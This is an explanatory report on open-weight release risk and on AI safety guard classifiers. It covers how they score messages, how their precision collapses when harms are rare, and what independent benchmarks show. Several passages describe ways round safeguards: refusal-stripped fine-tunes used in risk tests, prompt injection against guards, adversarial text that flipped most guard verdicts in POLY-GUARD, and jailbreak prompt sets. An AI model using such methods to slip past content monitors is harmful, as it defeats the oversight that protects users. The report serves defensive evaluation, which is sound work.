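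About two weeks later, Thinking Machines described its tests in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on dangerous tasks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. It found that these versions gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models could provide. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release, and one of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous capabilities in the same subjects.

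This study is narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes removing refusals but not training the model to be better at biology or hacking, so it may not have tested what a skilled attacker could add. It also gives no scores and doesn't name the models it used for comparison, so outsiders can't check how close the results were. The company says Inkling is not among the most capable models at the frontier. Under a strict definition of "frontier", gpt-oss may therefore still be the only frontier open-weight model with such a published test, though it is no longer the only large one.

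### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

OpenAI and Thinking Machines justified their releases partly by marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another may do little to stop them, while researchers and businesses lose its benefits. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning when a model only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get.

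Two equally capable models can pose different risks, because one might be easier to customise or cheaper to run. UK AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short cybersecurity tasks that both solved every time. Based on the developers' advertised prices, it estimated an average cost of $12.50 per task for Claude and $0.28 for DeepSeek. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek. Thinking Machines says it considered accessibility and customisation as well as capability when it assessed Inkling.

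The estimated risk of a release also depends on the baseline. A closed model may be as capable as a new open-weight one, but its provider can monitor users and close accounts, so older open-weight models are a better baseline for misuse that a closed provider would detect. A developer with the best open-weight model also has to consider how soon somebody else would release an equivalent. If a rival would do so in two months, the release brings the danger forward by two months, which is harmful if defenders need the time.

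The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases can accumulate. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of dangerous capability, and developers regard an increase of up to 4 points as negligible. If each release is compared only with the one before, ten releases could double the score to 80 without any developer exceeding the limit. An increase of 4 points is realistic, since the altered copies of gpt-oss beat DeepSeek R1-0528 by 3 to 5 points in SecureBio's tests. It can also be hard to detect, because some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide.

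The least cautious developer has the most influence over this process. Once the weights of a model like Kimi K3 are public, a more careful company can release an equally capable model and correctly say that it has added little risk. Each company's claim may be true, but together their releases have made attacks much easier than they were a few years earlier.

Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the combined effect of successive releases. They also argue for lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can't add controls after release. In the example above, an absolute limit of 70 would block the eighth release, which could reach 72, even if it was only 4 points better than the seventh. Outsiders can check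 that a developer has kept to such a limit only if they know what it is. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against an absolute limit, its High threshold, but would not tell even METR what that threshold was.

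## How a guard classifier reaches a verdict and how it is scored

Guard classifiers can protect a service that a company offers to the public, but they do nothing about people who run altered weights themselves. How much a guard helps a public service depends on the guard's design, the settings the company chooses and how rare harmful messages are in the service's traffic.

### From message to action

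Many guards are language models fine-tuned to output a label instead of a conversational reply, and they are usually smaller than the models they protect. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one that Meta built from a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The guard's input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to classify either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required answer format.

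A guard's verdict can depend on whether it classifies the user's message or the assistant's reply. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is harmless, but the reply counts as criminal planning, which a guard that checked only user messages would miss.

A language model chooses its next token by giving every candidate a number, called a logit, and converting these numbers into probabilities. Llama Guard's first token is either "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a risk score. Mistral's guard, Shieldstral, answers a question about the content with "yes" or "no". *Shieldstral* (2026) computes the score *s* from the logits of those two words alone:

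*s* = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no))

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. It is 0.5 when they are equal and about 0.986 when the logit for "yes" is higher by 4.25.

The operator then sets a threshold, and the guard flags anything that scores above it. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* gives the example of a children's educational platform where a user asks for a scary story about monsters that eat people. The request scores 0.531, so the guard flags it at a threshold of 0.3 or at the default of 0.5, but not at 0.7.

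Other software turns the verdict into an action. It might block the message, show a helpline number, send the conversation to a human reviewer or only keep a record. It also needs a rule for unreadable verdicts. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail, a library that gives many guards a common interface, treats an unreadable verdict as a failed check, according to its documentation page *Qwen3Guard*. This stops harmful content from passing because of a glitch, but a malfunctioning guard could then block everyone.

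### Llama Guard's trained categories

Llama Guard's taxonomy of harms covers violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. Meta's testers labelled 13,997 prompt-response pairs by category, and Meta used three-quarters of them for fine-tuning. The full set contains 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about self-harm, so Meta fine-tuned the guard on about 70 self-harm prompts at most.

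An operator can remove or replace Llama Guard's categories by editing the list in the input. To prepare it for this, Meta deleted the violated categories from the instructions in some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". The training still favours Meta's own definitions. When Inan and colleagues tested the guard on data labelled under OpenAI's policy, giving it that policy's categories and a few examples improved its performance only modestly. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the safety organisation ROOST, overstates this limitation by classing Llama Guard among models with built-in definitions and fixed taxonomies.

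Further fine-tuning can adapt a guard more thoroughly. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard fine-tuned on 20 per cent of the training data matched an ordinary Llama 2 model fine-tuned on all of it. But someone has to collect and label those examples, and do so again if the policy changes.

### Qwen3Guard's middle label

A guard with binary labels must classify content as safe or unsafe even when services differ on whether to allow it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the application's policy. The operator treats controversial content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

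The team had few examples of controversial content, so it derived the "controversial" label from disagreements between models. It split its training data in half and trained two guards on each half, one with more safe examples and the other with more unsafe ones, which made one guard more permissive than the other. Each pair then labelled the half it had not trained on, and the team marked an item as controversial if the two guards disagreed. The report is inconsistent about which mixture produced the stricter guard. The label therefore marks items whose classification changed with the training mixture, which are not quite the same as items people disagree about.

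Three labels give the operator only two settings, strict and loose. Mozilla.ai's library converts the labels to scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, which look like probabilities, but any threshold between 0 and 0.5 is equivalent to strict mode and any threshold between 0.5 and 1 to loose mode. Shieldstral's continuous score allows much finer adjustment.

Qwen3Guard also comes in a streaming version. Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, so a guard that needs the complete answer must delay the display or let the user read text that it may later flag. *SalamahBench* (2026), a study of safety in Arabic language models, explains that the streaming version labels the text again after each token, with one output for safety and another for the type of harm. This version can stop an answer partway through.

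The disadvantage of checking an answer after each token is that the guard has to judge unfinished text. It may see an answer quote a dangerous claim before it sees the refutation. A 500-token answer also gives the guard 500 chances to raise a false alarm, although these are far from independent because each partial text contains the one before. The Qwen Team reports that this version performs modestly worse than the one that reads whole answers.

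### Policies supplied at run time

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard that takes the operator's written policy together with the content and writes out its reasoning before its verdict. A traditional classifier instead has to infer the policy from thousands of examples that people labelled according to it, so changing the policy requires new labels and more training. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator can change the policy by editing its text. A video game forum, for example, could use it to find posts about cheating, a category that no standard taxonomy includes.

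The quality of the verdict depends partly on how well the operator writes the policy. OpenAI's guide recommends four sections: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and examples close to the boundary. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually". Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. Putting several policies in one prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount.

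Operators who lack the expertise to write a policy can start from an existing one. In March 2026, OpenAI released policies on risks to teenagers, such as dangerous viral challenges and harmful body ideals (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). Operators can use them without retraining the guard.

Written reasoning helps a reviewer see why a post was flagged and which rule needs rewording, but it isn't a reliable record of how the guard applied the policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can include invented content, even policy language that the operator never supplied. A reviewer should check any rule cited in the reasoning against the policy.

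The guard also returns a verdict without a calibrated probability, as Mozilla.ai's page *gpt-oss-safeguard* notes, so the operator has no score on which to set a threshold. OpenAI's guide shows how to request a confidence level such as "high", but that is a word the model generates, not a measured probability. To make the guard more lenient, the operator has to rewrite the policy and test the result.

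### Shieldstral and NVIDIA's current guard

Shieldstral is a guard model with three billion parameters that accepts text and images. Its operator supplies the policy at run time by writing an instruction that sets the context and strictness, and a yes-or-no question about the content. The model answers with a single token, without giving reasons, and is as fast as a simple classifier.

Mistral trained the guard on pairs in which the same text appears with two similar questions, so that its answer would depend on the question as well as the text. For example, the correct answer for a text that encourages physical violence might be "yes" when the question is about violence and "no" when it is about a related category. A guard that had only learned to recognise alarming text would get the second answer wrong. Mistral used about 54 million training examples, mostly converted from public datasets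 whose categories and labels differed.

Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* recommends one policy per question. A service with ten policies must therefore run the guard ten times to get a verdict on each, or ask one broad question and learn less about what is wrong. Mistral also warns that the guard can be less reliable on coded or transliterated text and on very long documents.

NVIDIA's current guard, released in June 2026, offers both approaches. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model that takes a prompt, an optional image and an optional response, and labels the prompt and response separately. It applies a standard taxonomy unless the operator supplies a policy, and the operator can switch on written reasoning. For an earlier guard with the same switch, NVIDIA recommended leaving reasoning off for standard categories, where speed matters,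 and turning it on for complex or unfamiliar policies. Reasoning raised some of the current guard's scores on custom policies and lowered others.

### Cost, delay and typical errors

The table compares the designs. The errors in the last column follow from how each guard works or from weaknesses that its developer acknowledges.

| Guard | Source of the policy | Output | Cost and delay | Typical error |
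|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Six trained categories, which the operator can edit | Safe or unsafe, with a probability and categories | Low | Misses harms outside its categories or in languages other than English |
| Qwen3Guard | Nine trained categories | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with categories | Low; the streaming version can stop an answer early | Blocks or passes too much when the mode doesn't suit the service |
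| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text from the operator | Verdict and reasoning | High | Misapplies vague or overlong policies |
| Shieldstral | A question from the operator | Score from 0 to 1 | Low for each question | Misjudges disguised or very long text |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Standard taxonomy or text from the operator | Safe or unsafe, with optional categories and reasoning | Low without reasoning | Flags acceptable content when the standard taxonomy is too strict |

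All of these guards read text that an attacker may have written. Inan and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection could alter or bypass Llama Guard's verdict, and the same danger applies to any guard built from a language model.

Gpt-oss-safeguard costs more to run than Shieldstral because it writes out its reasoning before its verdict. If that reasoning takes 200 tokens, the model runs 200 generation steps before it reaches the answer, while Shieldstral needs one. On a busy platform, the extra steps increase both the bill and the time each user waits. Memory doesn't explain the difference, since the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model fits on a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, as TechInformed reports from its model card, and so does Shieldstral.

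OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select which content its internal reasoning guard checks. It sometimes runs the slower guard in the background while the user reads the answer. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16 per cent of total computing power in some of its recent launches. OpenAI has also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform the more flexible gpt-oss-safeguard on the same task.

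### Precision, recall and F1

Testers sort a guard's verdicts on labelled items into four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a harmful item that the guard flags, and a false negative (FN) is a harmful item that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a harmless item that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless item that it passes. The usual measures are:

- Recall, *R* = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that the guard flags.
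- False-positive rate, *F* = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that it flags.
- Precision, *P* = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are harmful.
- F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which combines precision and recall in one number from 0 to 1.

Suppose a guard has a recall of 84 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, and testers give it 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items. It flags 840 of the harmful items and 50 of the harmless ones. Its precision is 840/890, or about 94 per cent, and its F1 is about 0.89.

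F1 can also be written as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so it gives missed harmful items (FN) and false alarms (FP) equal weight, though few services would consider them equally bad. For a counselling service, failing to notice a suicidal user is much worse than showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it.

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so the score depends heavily on the share of harmful items in the test. A useless guard that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 on a test that is half harmful and 0.95 on one that is 90 per cent harmful. If every item is harmful, false positives are impossible and precision is 100 per cent, so a guard that catches only 55 per cent of the items has an F1 of 0.71. NVIDIA reports 55 per cent accuracy and an F1 of 0.71 for its guard on prompts from one image benchmark, and a reader who looked only at the F1 could easily miss how many harmful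 prompts got through.

Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by measuring precision and recall at every possible one. Inan and colleagues plot the results as a curve and report the area under it, which would be 1 for a perfect guard. This is useful for comparing guards that return scores, but an operator eventually has to choose a threshold. The method doesn't work for a guard that returns only a verdict.

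### When harmful messages are rare

Now suppose the same guard checks one million real messages, of which 0.1 per cent are harmful. It catches 840 of the 1,000 harmful messages, as before, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 49,950 messages. Only about 1.7 per cent of the 50,790 messages it flags are harmful, and its F1 falls from 0.89 to 0.03.

The guard hasn't become any worse at telling harmful from harmless messages. The number of harmless messages for each harmful one has risen from 1 to 999, and false alarms have risen with it. If *π* is the share of messages that are harmful, precision is:

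*P* = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

The same guard has a precision of 65 per cent when a tenth of the messages are harmful, and 15 per cent when one in a hundred is. A balanced test can measure recall and the false-positive rate well because it contains enough harmful items, but its precision and F1 apply only to traffic with the same share of harmful messages. To estimate a guard's precision in use, a company has to know roughly how rare harmful messages are on its own service.

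A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each false alarm would need 416 hours to check all 49,950. If the software blocked every flagged message instead, someone who sent 20 harmless messages would have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one being blocked, assuming the errors were independent.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful messages. The next table shows invented figures for a guard at three thresholds. The middle row uses the threshold discussed above.

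| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 on the balanced test | Harmful messages caught per million | False alarms per million | F1 on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93% | 12% | 0.91 | 930 | 119,880 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 5% | 0.89 | 840 | 49,950 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 1.5% | 0.82 | 700 | 14,985 | 0.08 |

The lowest threshold has the best F1 on the balanced test and the worst on real traffic. A company that picks its threshold by maximising F1 on a public benchmark could therefore get far more false alarms than it can handle. A threshold of 0.7 raises fewer false alarms than 0.3 but lets through 230 more harmful messages, so the company has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more harmful message.

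The rarity of harmful messages also affects how an operator should read a score. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) calls the guard's score "calibrated", which normally means that about 90 per cent of items scoring 0.9 violate the policy. If that were true on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, but only 0.1 per cent of real messages were harmful, about 0.9 per cent of the real messages scoring 0.9 would violate the policy.

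When harmful messages are this rare, a guard with 84 per cent recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.084 per cent, or one false alarm in roughly 1,200 harmless messages, for half of its flags to be correct. A test with 1,000 harmless items is too small to confirm a rate that low. Confirming it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,600 harmless items with no false alarms.

The false-positive rate may differ between a test and real traffic. Testers often include harmless items that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and these are harder to classify than most everyday messages. The rate also varies with the kind of harmless content. NVIDIA estimated its guard's rate on three collections of ordinary questions about images, which it assumed to be entirely harmless, and got results from 0.1 to 6 per cent.

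A guard with a precision of 1.7 per cent can still be useful. Harmful messages are about 17 times as common among those it flags as in the traffic as a whole, so a second, more careful check has far fewer messages to process. The guard can also run second, after a filter that uses little compute. If that filter has a recall of 99 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, the guard checks about 101,000 messages instead of a million. It catches about 832 harmful ones, only eight fewer than before, and raises 4,995 false alarms instead of 49,950. Precision rises to about 14 per cent.

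The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the guard is more likely to wrongly flag a harmless message if the filter has already done so. The guard also can't catch harmful messages that the filter missed, which is why OpenAI wants high recall from its small classifiers.

### When two correct guards disagree

All of these measures compare a guard's verdicts with labels assigned under a particular policy, so the same verdict on the same item could be right under one policy and wrong under another.

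Under Llama Guard's self-harm guidelines, if a user expresses an intention to harm themselves, any reply that doesn't link to health resources is a violation, even if it is entirely supportive. Qwen3Guard's definition covers content that advocates self-harm, directly encourages it or describes methods. A supportive reply without such a link is therefore unsafe under Llama Guard's guidelines but apparently safe under Qwen3Guard's, so the two guards could give it different verdicts even if each applied its own policy correctly.

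The policy can also change a single guard's verdict. In NVIDIA's example, its guard labels a question about which supplements might reduce cholesterol as unsafe under the standard taxonomy but safe under a custom policy that allows general health advice. In a test by Mistral, Shieldstral gave an insulting message that hinted at revenge scores of 0.998 for harassment, 0.798 for threats and 0.007 for hate speech against a protected group.

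Disagreement of this kind lowers a guard's scores even when the guard makes no mistakes. Suppose a benchmark labels 1,000 items harmful, 100 of them only because its policy defines "harm" more strictly than the guard's operator does. A guard that follows the operator's policy perfectly would flag the other 900 items and nothing else, so its recall would be 90 per cent and its F1 about 0.95.

The Qwen Team found that public benchmarks differ in this way. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored 15 points higher in strict mode than in loose mode on prompts from Aegis, NVIDIA's dataset, and about 12 points lower on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Policies differed more for prompts than for responses. The team suggests that some benchmarks label borderline prompts safe on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while others label risky prompts unsafe so that they are blocked before the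 model can answer. A company's choice between these approaches should depend partly on how well its main model refuses.

A safe-or-unsafe score can hide disagreement about the type of harm. When Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with older moderation tools, they counted an item as flagged if the tool assigned it to any harmful category, even the wrong one. This is reasonable if the software blocks every flagged item. But if the software shows a helpline for self-harm and suspends accounts for threats, a guard that mistakes self-harm for a threat could get someone in distress suspended.

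A company can separate a guard's errors from differences of policy by having people label a sample of its messages, including ones the guard passed, under the company's own rules. If the guard and the reviewers disagree mostly about one kind of content, such as medical advice, changing the policy or the mode may be enough. If the disagreements have nothing in common, the company probably needs a better guard.

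## Independent tests of guard classifiers

Researchers outside the companies that build guards have compared many of them on common test sets, but the resulting rankings often conflict. A guard can have the highest recall in one study and perform worst on unfamiliar prompts in another. Much of the conflict arises because testers defined harmful content differently and ran the guards in different ways.

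### Fourteen guards on 79,331 items

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 guards on 79,331 English items from four public datasets. They ranked the guards by recall because they consider a missed harmful item worse than a false alarm. The four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard came first, with a recall of 83.97 per cent. Some larger guards missed most of the harmful items, including Meta's 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 (67 per cent missed) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (75 per cent missed).

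RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text, supplies 85 per cent of the items behind these results, including every harmless one. Harsh and colleagues labelled the dataset using scores from Perspective API, an automated tool that rates text for qualities such as profanity and threat. They counted an item as harmful if its highest score was above 0.5. Their counts for other cut-offs imply that more than half of the dataset's items scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so a guard could disagree with many of these labels without making an obvious mistake.

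Each score also averages the toxicity of a prompt and its continuation, but Harsh and colleagues say they tested the guards only on prompts. If so, some labels depend on text that was missing from the guards' input.

Ranking guards by recall alone favours those that flag more content, since a guard that flagged everything would rank first. The table therefore includes false-positive rates, calculated from the study's recall and precision.

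| Guard | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict mode | 84% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B (NVIDIA) | 77% | 31% |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 74% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 69% | 25% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose mode | 47% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 25% | 7% |

Qwen3Guard ranked first for recall only because Harsh and colleagues used its strict mode, which treats its "controversial" label as unsafe. In loose mode it would have ranked tenth. Strict mode also flagged nearly half of the harmless items. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for true and false positives and negatives, Nemotron Safety Guard ranked first and strict Qwen3Guard fifth.

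Strictness doesn't fully explain the results, because even in loose mode Qwen3Guard caught more harmful items than Llama Guard 4 and raised fewer false alarms. The false-positive rates are approximate, however, and the study's error charts imply higher rates for several guards, including 21 per cent for gpt-oss-safeguard.

Gpt-oss-safeguard depends on the policy its operator writes. Harsh and colleagues gave it a policy for each category of harm but did not print the policies, so readers can't check whether these followed OpenAI's advice on definitions and borderline examples. The guard caught more than 80 per cent of items from two sets of plainly harmful requests, but only 20 per cent from RealToxicityPrompts and 9 per cent of those labelled as profanity. A policy that barely covered rude language could produce that pattern, but it would not explain why the guard caught only 61 per cent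 of items about suicide and self-harm when Qwen3Guard caught 98 per cent.

Other guards may also have been at a disadvantage. GuardReasoner normally reasons before it gives a verdict, but the testers used a simplified prompt to ask for a one-word answer. Llama Guard 4 caught only 12 per cent of the profane items, while Nemotron Safety Guard, whose taxonomy lists profanity as a category, caught 85 per cent. For a company that allows swearing, this difference is no reason to prefer Nemotron.

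### Three datasets with published policies

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, includes every prompt and policy the guards received. The policy for gpt-oss-safeguard follows the structure OpenAI recommends and contains six examples. Anyone who thinks the policy is unsuitable can change it and repeat the test.

Artificial Analysis tested guard classifiers on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. WildGuardTest contains synthetic and human-written requests, and ToxicChat contains real messages to a chatbot. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts. The company did not test the guards on responses, although some of them can check responses.

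Artificial Analysis's headline figure is the unweighted average of a guard's F1 scores on three datasets. F1 depends on how common harmful prompts are, and only about 7 per cent of ToxicChat prompts are toxic, while 44 per cent of XSTest prompts are unsafe. A guard with a recall of 84 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent on both would have an F1 of about 0.67 on ToxicChat and 0.88 on XSTest. Artificial Analysis also reports recall and the share of safe prompts that each guard allowed, neither of which depends on the proportion of harmful prompts.

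The people who labelled the three datasets did not use the company's policy, so guards that apply it closely may score lower. Artificial Analysis ran the comparison, which included several NVIDIA guards, in partnership with NVIDIA and says it did the analysis independently.

### A test with 145 new prompts

All the data in those two comparisons was public before the tests, so the guards might have been trained on some of it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tried to measure how much this matters by testing ten guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Accuracy here means the share of prompts that a guard classified in agreement with their labels.

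The eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0 per cent, but its accuracy on the new ones was only 33.8 per cent. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points. Young concludes that guards should be judged mainly by how well they generalise, not by their overall accuracy.

The new set has a smaller proportion of harmless prompts than the public set. The public set has 500 harmless prompts and 800 that are harmful or attempt a jailbreak, while the new set has only ten harmless prompts. A guard that rarely flags anything will therefore be less accurate on the new set, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. The last two columns of the table give estimates of that share, assuming that each guard did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts overall.

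| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Llama Guard 3 lost 26 points of accuracy between the two sets but caught nearly the same share of harmful prompts in both, so most of its apparent loss comes from the different mix of prompts. Qwen3Guard still lost about 60 points when only harmful prompts were counted, so the mix does not explain most of its loss.

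A small drop is also a poor reason to choose a guard. Granite Guardian 3.3 8B scored 38 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones, but it did about as well as the 5B version on the new prompts, within an eight-point margin of error, and much better on the public ones. Choosing the 5B version for its smaller drop would sacrifice a great deal of protection against known attacks for little or no improvement on new ones.

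The 5B version's low starting score may be misleading. Young reports that it correctly flagged 49.9 per cent of harmful prompts, but elsewhere that it allowed 12.5 per cent. The other 38 per cent were presumably answers that his software could not read as a verdict and counted as errors. If so, the guard caught about 80 per cent of the harmful prompts for which it gave a readable verdict. Harsh and colleagues excluded unreadable answers, so such answers would not have lowered a guard's score in their study.

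Some of the unreadable answers may come from a failure that Young calls "helpful mode", in which the guard replies to the prompt as a chatbot would. He found this in 11.1 per cent of the 5B guard's responses and 13.6 per cent of Nemotron Safety Guard's. Young warns that this turns a defence into a source of harmful content. But the content would reach users only if the application showed them the guard's output, and most applications would only look for a verdict. The more common danger is that the software continues when the verdict is missing.

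### Contamination or a different kind of prompt

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes material from the test. A contaminated guard may recognise a prompt without having learned what makes it harmful. The public jailbreaks in Young's test include a collection from 2022 and 2023, which guard developers have had years to train on. Qwen3Guard caught more of the public harmful prompts than WildGuard or Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, but fewer of the new ones. Contamination could produce this pattern.

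The new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones. Many public prompts ask openly for something harmful or use a familiar jailbreak. Most of the new ones present a request as research or ordinary business, and the ten guards together misclassified 97 per cent of the business prompts. The new prompts might be harder even for a guard that had never been trained on a public benchmark.

Some of the new labels are also debatable. In one of Young's prompts, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. A shop might want its chatbot to refuse, but the request involves none of the harms in Qwen3Guard's taxonomy, so the guard would be right to pass it. Another prompt asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. The eight groups of new prompts that include these examples total 135, exactly the number labelled for refusal, so Young apparently expected guards to block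 that question too. The study reports high agreement on the labels, but two people can agree closely while applying a policy that no guard was built to follow.

Harsh and colleagues found that the 4B version of Qwen3Guard missed 45 per cent of the prompts from StrongREJECT, a public set of forbidden requests, while five other guards caught every one. This makes it harder to argue that Qwen3Guard simply memorised public benchmarks. Either the other five had trained on similar material or Qwen3Guard is particularly weak on these prompts. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo et al., 2024), tested 18 defences and found that results varied significantly with the style of jailbreak.

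Young says that his study cannot prove contamination. A better test would compare the public prompts with new ones that match them in topic, style and difficulty. If a guard did much worse on the new ones, contamination would be the likely explanation. On the present evidence, differences in content and labelling probably explain much of the drop, and contamination may have added to it.

### Guards under attack

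Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested guards with text designed to mislead them. They collected more than 150 safety policies from eight areas, including finance, law, education and social media, and extracted over 1,000 rules. Language models with weak safeguards then wrote examples that broke the rules, along with safe versions on the same topics. The dataset has over 100,000 items.

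Before any attack, the 19 guards' results varied widely by area. Granite Guardian 5B had an F1 of 0.85 on finance, where Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored zero. The finance rules cover matters such as insider trading and money laundering, so Azure may have scored zero because it was built for other harms. Most guards did better on conversations than on single messages about programming or cybersecurity. Tests that use isolated prompts, including those by Young and by Harsh and colleagues, may therefore underestimate how well guards work when they have more context.

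For the attack test, Kang and colleagues chose five of the most advanced guards and used only items that all five had flagged. They added misleading text to each item and refined that text automatically, using feedback from models. The table gives the share of items that each guard then classified as safe.

| Guard | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 5B | 92.8% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 77.6% |
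| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | 67.7% |
| A guard using OpenAI's GPT-4o | 64.5% |
| WildGuard | 19.8% |

Every guard had flagged every item before the attack, so the attack must have caused these failures. Granite Guardian flagged about 7 per cent of the items afterwards. The rates could differ for ordinary traffic, since items that all five guards flag as harmful are probably clearer than average. The guards also failed less often when the violation was serious. WildGuard, for example, almost never failed on practices that the European Union's AI Act prohibits.

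The ranking might change with different attacks. If the feedback used to refine the text came from only some of the guards, the attacks would exploit those guards' weaknesses better. Kang and colleagues also attacked only harmful items, so a guard that flagged any message with strange text attached would look very robust.

WildGuard does seem to flag a lot of harmless content in some areas. If half of the items about European data-protection law were harmless, its scores imply a false-positive rate of about 82 per cent on them, compared with 19 per cent for Granite Guardian 5B. On messages between social media users, the rates were about 39 and 23 per cent. Some of WildGuard's resistance to attacks may therefore come from a tendency to label content harmful, which would frustrate users of a real service. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because WildGuard also resisted nearly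 two-thirds of attacks in the human resources data, where its false-positive rates were only about 16 and 20 per cent in the two parts. Granite Guardian resisted fewer than 1 per cent of attacks in that area.

### Languages other than English

Most of these studies used only English. GuardBench, a benchmark by Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez, combines 40 datasets and also tests guards on German, French, Italian and Spanish prompts. Its leaderboard gives F1 scores for 15 guards, each tested on more than 30,000 prompts per language. The leaderboard does not include Qwen3Guard or WildGuard.

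| Guard | English | German | French | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 90.1 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 84.8 | 86.4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 88.0 | 83.8 | 84.1 | 83.1 | 84.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 82.5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| MD-Judge v0.1 | 86.1 | 68.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 72.1 |

MD-Judge ranks sixth of the 15 guards on English prompts but fourteenth on Italian ones, so a company choosing a guard for an Italian service could not rely on its English score. Granite Guardian lost only about four to five points in each language. IBM says it trained the guard only on English data, and one of its researchers attributes the small loss to the underlying language model's knowledge of other languages.

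F1 doesn't show whether a guard misses more harmful prompts in Italian or raises more false alarms, and a company might respond differently to each problem. All four languages are widely used in Western Europe, so good results in them are weak evidence of how a guard performs in Swahili or Bengali, for which a language model usually has much less training text.

### Confidence scores

Companies that set a threshold or send uncertain cases to human reviewers also need to know how far to trust a guard's confidence. Hu, in *Safety-Flag*, tested four guards on about 1,200 items from six public benchmarks, half of them harmful. The July 2026 study measured expected calibration error (ECE), which compares a guard's confidence with how often it is right. Testers sort the verdicts into groups with similar confidence and calculate

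ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where *n*_b is the number of verdicts in group *b* and *N* is the total. If a guard has an average confidence of 95 per cent in a group but gets only 80 per cent of the verdicts right, that group has a gap of 0.15. A perfectly calibrated guard has an ECE of zero.

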